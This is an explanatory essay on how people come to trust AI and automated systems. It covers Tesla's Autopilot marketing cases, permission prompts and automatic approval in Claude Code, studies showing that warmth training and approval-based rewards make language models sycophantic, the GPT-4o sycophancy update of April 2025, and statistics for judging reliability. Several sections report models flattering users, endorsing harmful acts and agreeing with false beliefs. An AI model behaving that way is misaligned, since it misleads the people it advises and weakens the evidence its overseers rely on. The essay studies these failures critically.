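Many people won't check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave people fact-checking tools and found that they still relied on the chatbot. Some participants always checked its answers and others never did, and whether they checked depended on the characteristics of the user. If the same is true outside the experiment, a general warning can change the behaviour only of people who check some of the time.

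### The name "Autopilot"

A product's name is a cue people get before they use the product. Tesla named its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". These features could steer and control speed in some conditions, but the driver had to supervise them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) brought a case against Tesla over its marketing. According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla's website had described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not operate autonomously when Tesla published this, and the DMV said in February 2026 that they still could not.

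In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that it followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The name is ambiguous even though pilots stay on duty while an aircraft's autopilot is running. Drivers who know this may take the name as a reminder to pay attention, but others may think the car can manage without them.

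Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that the company discontinued the Autopilot feature altogether in the United States and Canada. In February 2026 Tesla sued to overturn the DMV's finding, arguing that regulators had wrongly labelled it a false advertiser.

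Results in other courts have been mixed. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal 2019 crash. The driver had Autopilot on and was bending down to pick up his phone when the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed a 22-year-old woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The award against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages.

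Tesla settled another case in September 2026, shortly before a jury could hear it. A Model S with Autopilot on had hit a fire engine in California in 2023, killing the driver. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the judge called the name Autopilot misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go forward, but dismissed a claim of concealment. The settlement terms are secret. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, undid a class action accusing Tesla of misleading consumers about self-driving, as Law360's *Transpo Tracker* reports. That ruling concerned whether buyers could sue as a group, not whether the marketing misled them.

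We can't tell from these outcomes how many drivers misunderstood the name. A regulator can find a name misleading because of what it suggests, but measuring its effect on trust requires evidence about what drivers believed and did. The driver in the Miami case may have bent down because he trusted the name, because the car had driven well on earlier trips, or because he wanted his phone and didn't think.

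### Misleading and informative design

The name "Autopilot" is a fairly clear case of a cue that suggested something untrue. Other cues are true but don't support what users infer from them. The German university did provide its chatbot, but the university's logo could still mislead people who took it as a sign of accuracy.

We can often tell whether a cue is informative by asking whether it would change if the property it seems to indicate got worse. A friendly greeting would stay the same if the system became less reliable. In Łajewska and Balog's study, a notice that an answer had no traceable origin passes this test because it appeared only on answers without sources.

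Some design makes information easier to use without showing how good it is. If Ruth's chatbot put the dose, the timing and the warnings on separate lines, she would make fewer mistakes in following correct advice. But she would also find wrong advice easier to follow, and might trust it more because it looked clear. Medical advice should still be easy to read. Liao and Sundar accept that some irrelevant cues are unavoidable because they serve users in other ways. They suggest making these cues less prominent while people are still forming their trust, or directing attention to more relevant ones.

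Designers can mislead users without meaning to, even with a truthful explanation, because some people treat any explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

### What users accept by changing nothing

A *default* is what a product does unless the user changes a setting. For a chatbot, defaults can determine whether the company may train future models on a conversation, how long the company keeps the text, and whether the program carries personal details from one conversation to the next. These defaults differ between products, and companies can change them.

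Suppose that memory is on by default and Ruth mentions her husband's diagnosis in March. In June she asks about grapefruit, and the chatbot takes the diagnosis into account. This could make the advice safer. It could also make the chatbot seem to care about her husband, and so increase her trust in answers where memory makes no difference. The company has also stored a medical fact about a man who never used the product. Ruth didn't consider any of this because the interface didn't prompt her to.

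In one of Schlicker and colleagues' examples, Alice cares about privacy and reads the terms of service, while Bob simply accepts them. Bob's acceptance is not evidence that the terms are good, or even that he thinks they are. People may keep a default because they approve of it, because they don't care, or because they don't know that an alternative exists. A company that reports how many users left a memory feature on has measured a kind of reliance, which may not involve trust.

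People who know they can change a default setting don't always do so. In Hannig and colleagues' survey, 78.4 percent of those who used both products knew that they could change the university chatbot's default model, but only 41.4 percent had ever done so. This is a mild example, since the default, GPT-4o, may have suited the people who kept it.

Defaults can protect people who know nothing about them. The university excluded conversations from training whether or not users asked it to. But 14.7 percent of those who used both products got none of five factual questions about the university's chatbot right, and only 21.6 percent got all five right. Some users were probably safer than they had reason to believe. Elsewhere, people have overestimated their safety. Hannig and colleagues mention Samsung employees who leaked confidential data through ChatGPT, and attribute the leaks to false expectations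 of privacy.

### Approval prompts and automatic approval

For programs that act on a user's behalf, the most important default is often whether they ask before acting. Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, can run commands on a user's computer, including commands that delete files or send data elsewhere. By default, it originally asked for permission before each action.

Users can approve a command without reading it, so an approval prompt may give them less control than it seems to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve those too.

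Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

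If people approve 86.4 percent of dangerous commands, the likelihood ratio of an approval as evidence of safety can't exceed 100/86.4, or about 1.16, even if they approve every safe command. After 50 prompts, the limit is about 1.05. A record of a human approving every action would then be almost no evidence that the actions were safe, though it might reassure that person and their employer.

The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they worked in a test environment on projects that weren't their own. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. But all the testers worked under similar conditions, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that repeated prompts weaken people's attention.

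According to Anthropic, users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because someone may reject a safe plan for taking the wrong approach. But they do show that users of the same product can object much more often to one kind of question than to another.

Many users stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. Part of the increase may come from people who always wanted fewer interruptions and gradually learned to change the default. Selection may also explain part of it, since people who distrust an agent are less likely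 to use it 750 times.

In response to the worry about automatic approval, Anthropic argues that experienced users supervise in another way. They interrupt Claude Code in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. On this view, beginners inspect every step in advance, while experienced users watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong, so oversight depends on being able to step in when it matters.

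This is plausible, and automatic approval isn't always negligent. A programmer who reads the finished code carefully may supervise more effectively than one who clicks "yes" 80 times. But the rate of interruptions doesn't show whether people stop the dangerous actions. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, the most common was that the person wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). An interruption also comes too late if the command has already deleted the only copy of a file.

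In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans so that an automated check, instead of the user, reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as too risky. In Anthropic's experiment, this check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

If these results hold in ordinary use, the change could make people safer while making some feel less in control, because they no longer see the prompts. Others may feel safer only because nothing interrupts them. Either way, their feelings would depend on the number of prompts, which is a poor guide to how many dangerous commands get through.

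## What happens when a model is trained to be warm or to win approval?

A greeting or a logo affects how people see a chatbot's answers but doesn't change the answers themselves. A company can also train the underlying language model to sound kind, and that training may change what the chatbot tells Ruth about tablets as well as its tone.

### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of warmth training on five models: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies to be warmer. They then fine-tuned the five models, training them a little further on the rewritten replies so that they would write in the same way.

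*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a 2025 preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, includes the instructions for the rewriting. GPT-4o had to sound like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", validate people's feelings and offer reassurance, while keeping every fact unchanged. Reassurance is not purely a matter of style, because telling a worried person that a symptom is probably nothing makes a claim about the symptom.

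The researchers asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent wrong, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the average increase was 7.4 points.

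The gap changed when the researchers added a sentence or two about the user to each question.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Small differences between rows mean little because these figures come from several statistical analyses, one of which put the gap for the question alone at 6.8 points. Suppose Ruth writes that she feels low and thinks she can double her husband's tablet tomorrow to make up for the one he missed. If she is wrong about the tablet, her message combines an emotion with a false belief, which is where warmth training did the most damage. A warm reply that agreed with her would probably also comfort her.

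The article's abstract gives a much larger rise in errors: 10 to 30 points. The article doesn't derive this range. The average for plain questions is below it, and even the averages for sadness and false beliefs are close to its lower end. The range presumably describes particular models under particular conditions, because the models differed widely. In one chart of lost accuracy, the labelled scale runs to 25 points for Qwen-32b but only to 6 for GPT-4o. For a typical question in the experiment, 7.4 points is the better figure.

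The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the same title (2026) gives an example of the errors. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax. A warm model might call coughing an interesting response and add that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

### Was warmth the cause?

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning alone explained the warm models' errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 percent of the conditions.

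The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often. Adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing three models to be warm, without fine-tuning, had smaller and less consistent effects, though errors rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

The models trained to be warm did about as well as the originals on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and on a test of school mathematics, except for Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that ran only these tests would have seen little sign of a problem.

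One likely reason is that the models still had the knowledge but used it differently in conversation. A multiple-choice answer is just a letter, whereas a free-text reply leaves room to reassure, hedge or agree. The standard tests also don't include a sad user or one with a mistaken opinion. All four question sets that revealed the problem are also popular tests, so how testers ask the questions may matter as much as which questions they choose. Ibrahim and colleagues say they don't yet know which features of a task bring out the errors.

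Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that another control was missing. They say that isolating the effect of warmth also requires training a model on the same conversations with the original replies unchanged. They trained three small models this way on 15,870 conversations from the same source. This neutral training cut Llama's score on the mathematics test from 39 to 25 percent and its score on common misconceptions from 74 to 65 percent. Warm training also lowered the misconceptions score to 65 percent.

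Both teams tested trivia, misconceptions and medicine, so Shi and colleagues' three models give nine comparisons between warm and neutral training. The warm version did worse in four, better in four and the same in one. This is strong evidence that, in small models, much of the damage can come from the fine-tuning data.

It doesn't explain why Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models held up after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Differences between the two studies' methods might matter. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, and their neutral replies were ChatGPT's original ones, from 2023 or earlier. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold replies. Shi and colleagues also didn't fine-tune any model as large as Llama-70b or GPT-4o. Warmth training probably did cause some of the errors in the larger models, but how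 much of the 7.4 points it accounts for is uncertain.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy or good advice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for it in advice about personal matters, where there is often no fact to check. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, three sets of messages:

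- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, all of which the forum's users had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature

On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The 49 percent figure seems to be a difference in percentage points, because a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. The models took the poster's side in 51 percent of the Reddit disputes and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful or dishonest acts.

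Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers set up to respond in one of those two ways.

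| | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The figures compare average ratings after affirming replies with those after critical ones. The researchers also had participants write to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read critical replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirming ones.

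People nevertheless preferred the affirming AI. In the first and third experiments, they rated its competence 6 to 8 percent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 percent higher. They also rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. Participants often described the affirming AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in the reply that gave worse advice, at least by the forum's standards, so the likelihood ratio of that trust was probably below 1. The live chats support this conclusion less directly, because nobody had established who was right in those conflicts, and some people who left feeling vindicated may have been right.

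The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the gap in trust may come from people's dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

### Warm words and warm training

Cheng and colleagues' first experiment varied tone separately from content. Some participants read a friendly, human-like reply, and others read a machine-like one that took the same position. The tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to adopt a warm tone and found that the content of the models' answers changed too. The two results are compatible, because a warm tone may do little harm by itself even if training a model to use it may also lead to more wrong answers.

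But tone may matter more when people don't know the answer. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

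People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's (p = 0.030). The estimates imply that warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer and nearly doubled the odds of agreeing with a right one, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The warm tone seems to have made people more inclined to accept answers in general, with no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The study found no clear fall in the accuracy of people's final answers when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because many of those who rejected its answer chose another wrong one.

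Neither warmth nor the correctness of the answer had a detectable effect on whether people checked it. People who generally trusted chatbots were less likely to open other websites.

In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but the reply changed their judgements just as much. Ruth could therefore be wary of her chatbot and still let it persuade her that she was right to shout at her sister.

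### How training on approval works

A company can unintentionally make a model agreeable by rewarding it for replies that people like. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure, called reinforcement learning. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, and scores them using reward signals that include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. It then trains the model to write more responses like the high-scoring ones and fewer like the low-scoring ones.

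The part of the score that comes from users rewards anything that makes them approve. Users approve of correct answers if they can recognise them, but they may also approve of confidence, praise and agreement. Training uses only the score, so it doesn't separate these causes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot is right 80 percent of the time, whether it writes in a plain or a pleasing style. When the style is plain, users approve of 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. When it is pleasing, they approve of 95 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones. Overall, users approve of 72 percent of plain replies and 94 percent of pleasing ones, so training for approval favours the pleasing style. Suppose this training raises the share of pleasing replies from 10 to 90 percent and teaches the model no new facts.

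| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Right answers that users approve | 81.5% | 93.5% |
| Wrong answers that users approve | 45% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio of approval | 1.81 | 1.10 |
| All answers that users approve | 74% | 92% |
| Chance that an approved answer is right | 88% | 81% |

The company's approval figures have improved greatly, but the chatbot is no more accurate. By Bayes' rule, a user's approval used to raise the chance that an answer was right from 80 to 88 percent, and now raises it only to 81. If every reply were pleasing, users would be only 1.06 times as likely to approve of a right answer as a wrong one. Disapproval remains more informative, since users are 2.3 times as likely to disapprove of a wrong answer as a right one. But they now disapprove of only 8 percent of answers, down from 26, so the company receives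 far fewer warnings.

Accuracy can also fall. When a user holds a false belief, a correct answer has to contradict it, and the user may prefer a wrong answer that confirms it. Rewarding approval then trains the model to agree. Other reward signals can counteract this, so the outcome depends on how much weight the company gives each one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI gave users' approval more weight in an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

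Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, called the model's responses "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

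The company had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the tests it required before release measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new model seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

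By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

In this case, a few expert testers' unease was better evidence than many users' approval. The testers had used earlier versions extensively and knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, so they had something to compare the new version with. The users in the A/B test were rating the same quality that the training had amplified. Still, user feedback after the full release helped reveal the problem within days.

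OpenAI's posts are the company's own account and include no measurements of how sycophantic the model became or how much each change contributed. They show that a model passed its user tests and was still unfit for release, but not that the thumbs-up signal was the main cause.

### Are the newest models better?

GPT-4o and the other models in these experiments are now old, and newer models are rarely sycophantic on the simplest tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a sycophancy rate of zero in 22 of 24 combinations of model, method and test. These tests used small samples of questions to check, for example, whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts a correct answer when the user objects. But on ten requests for personal advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning validated the user 80 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for human advisers.

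*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models released up to September 2026, including those behind the leading chat products. All gave more considerations in favour of the user's view than against it, which isn't always a fault, because some users' plans are good. The imbalance showed no significant trend after 2024.

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models. Another AI played a user who pressed for an unjustified conclusion over five messages, for example by insisting, citing experience or expressing distress. The models failed in 26 to 64 percent of these conversations. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94 percent came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed most of them.

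These rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where possible, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. An AI judge did the scoring and classed about two thirds of the failures as mild. The experiment also tested models as sold and didn't repeat the warmth training, so it can't show how much accuracy a current model would lose from that training.

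### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

A cold chatbot can also be dangerous. If Ruth expects a scolding, she may not mention that she has already given her husband the extra tablet, so the chatbot can't warn her. None of these experiments measured whether warmth leads people to disclose more, but a fair comparison of warm and cold chatbots would have to count such cases.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave models different standing instructions and scored sycophancy separately from failures to respond to the user's feelings.

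| Instructions | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: ignores or distorts feelings | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: ignores or distorts feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balance the two | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The instruction to put accuracy first nearly eliminated sycophancy but made the models much colder. The balanced instructions cut sycophancy by more than half in these two models without that loss of warmth. However, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the balanced instructions to score well under their own rules, so the result shows what is possible on this test and may not carry over to other conversations.

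Training can also reduce the conflict. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained their three models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the test tasks, which removed most of the loss in general ability. Making every reply warm still lowered the models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the models used a warm tone only for emotional support and a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere, two lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. These figures suggest that warmth applied everywhere does have a drawback, despite the paper's title.

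The effect also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 small and medium-sized models playing agreeable and disagreeable characters. Some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were much more sycophantic when playing agreeable characters, but others showed no such link or were less sycophantic.

So a warm manner doesn't have to make a chatbot less accurate, but keeping it accurate takes deliberate work, and Ruth can't see whether the company has done it. A kind reply about her husband's tablets could come from a model trained to be kind and truthful or from one trained mainly to please her.

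## Does a long run of good experiences show that a system is safe?

Ruth's four months without a known problem are some evidence that her chatbot is safe, and we can calculate how much.

### The rule of three

Suppose the chatbot has a fixed probability *p* of a serious failure in each conversation, and that conversations are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance of *n* conversations without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

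A high failure rate would make a long clean run very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the run, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which the run would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The *rule of three* puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after *n* independent trials without a failure. The true rate may be far lower. The bound means only that if the rate were higher, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

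Ruth has asked 400 questions, so her bound is 3/400, or about one serious failure in every 133 questions. Someone with 10,000 harmless conversations, which would take about 27 years at one a day, has a bound of 3 in 10,000.

Now suppose the true rate is one serious failure per million conversations. The person with 10,000 conversations has a 99 percent chance of never seeing one. If the same chatbot held a billion conversations a day, it would have about 1,000 serious failures daily.

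Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million clean conversations. No individual will ever have that many, but the service handles that many in less than five minutes. The company's users as a group might therefore seem able to supply the evidence that Ruth lacks.

### Why a million satisfied users are not a million tests

If a million people each had one conversation without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate. But the bound is valid only if the conversations are independent and someone would notice every failure.

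The users all share one model. If it is wrong about a particular pair of drugs, it will probably be wrong for most people who ask about them. If nobody has asked, a million conversations about other things won't reveal the fault. People also ask many of the same questions. In an extreme case, a million users might ask only 1,000 different questions, and the chatbot might answer each one the same way every time. Their conversations would then test only 1,000 answers, and the bound for a new question of the same general kind would be about 3 in 1,000. Real chatbots vary their answers and people vary their wording, so the effective number of tests is somewhere between 1,000 and a million.

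Asking a different company's chatbot helps less than one might expect. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. Using several versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. The teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for every program.

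Users also miss many failures. If they notice a share *d* of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

If users notice 1 in every 100 serious failures (*d* = 0.01), a million conversations without a complaint give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the rate of serious failures. This is the same bound as 10,000 properly checked conversations with no serious failures would give. Nobody can work out *d* from complaints alone, and it may be close to zero for leaked messages or harm to third parties.

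People who notice that a system has harmed them may stop using it. Suppose that a chatbot seriously harms 2,000 of its million users and that 1,500 of them leave. A survey of the remaining users would find that it had harmed about 1 in 2,000, but the real figure is 1 in 500.

Even when users report a problem, the record may be too crude to assess safety. A thumbs-down, for example, doesn't show whether an answer was dull or dangerous. Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a similar problem with self-driving cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. A car's log may show that its safety monitor failed, but not whether the monitor intervened unnecessarily or missed a danger. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

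### Updates and new tasks

The rule of three also assumes that *p* stays the same, but an update may change it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They think the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the new version for a long time without seeing it fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts testing as evidence for a reliability claim only if the testers used the same version of the software.

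On a strict view, Ruth's count goes back to zero on the day the company replaces the model, which seems too harsh if the new model is much like the old one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of an old record an assessor can keep. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through winter without a failure and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90 percent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free traffic situations in winter count as only about 120 in summer, because the method assumes the worst about whatever the assessor doesn't know. The car's software stayed the same, so the figure can't be applied to a retrained chatbot.

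A record also loses value when the task changes. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knew how to predict it in one environment from tests in another. If only 40 of Ruth's 400 questions were about medicines, her clean record on those 40 gives an upper bound of about 7 percent on the error rate for medicine questions. The other 360 questions, about recipes and roses, hardly help to lower that bound.

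### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced these problems long before chatbots existed. The usual requirement for critical aircraft systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what people can conclude from watching a program run without failure for t₀ hours if they start with no opinion about its failure rate. Averaging over the possible rates, and giving more weight to those that fit the clean run better, leads to a simple formula:

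chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

The chance of doubling the clean run is therefore always 50 percent. By this formula, Ruth's four good months give her a 50 percent chance of four more, but only a 1 in 11 chance of forty more. A system would need a billion clean hours, or about 114,000 years, to have a 50 percent chance of another billion without failure.

Repairing faults as they appear makes a program more reliable, but progress slows because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In one military-style control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, increasing the testing time almost twelvefold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. Research on some other large systems found that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

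The same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is more than a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives only one input a month, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days. Chatbots partly fit, since a company can run millions of test conversations at once. But someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that faster computers had made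 very large numbers of simulated tests feasible, so it mattered more whether the test equipment and the marking of the results were trustworthy.

They also clarified that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing is feasible. Some readers had misread them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses.

### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

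Self-driving cars are a good test of these arguments because crashes are easier to count than bad advice. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, compared the cars with human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

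The cars would probably cause some deaths, which makes their safety much harder to demonstrate. Showing that their death rate is 20 percent below the human rate would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so showing the same improvement in the injury rate would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

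These figures leave out what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses Bayes' theorem to include this knowledge. In its example, the engineers aim for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and an assessor is 90 percent confident that they have succeeded. This confidence might come from a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can check thoroughly.

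The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Being 95 percent confident requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test miles need to raise the odds by a factor of only about 2.1 (the likelihood ratio). This takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. The calculation is still cautious, because it assumes that if the engineers failed, the car is barely worse than a human driver, which is the hardest kind of failure to detect.

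An assessor who starts with 10 percent confidence needs a likelihood ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles of testing. The Bayesian approach can therefore require more testing than RAND did. It makes testing practical only for people who already have good evidence, and a company's past successes provide only a modest amount. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight safe models in a row would justify 90 percent confidence in the ninth, provided that the ninth resembles the others and that someone had established that those eight were safe.

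Regulators can also ask for less confidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how this might work for a new type of aircraft. Flight tests need to justify confidence only in a small fleet's first six months. If those months pass without a failure, they help justify flying a larger fleet for the next six.

### Waymo's record

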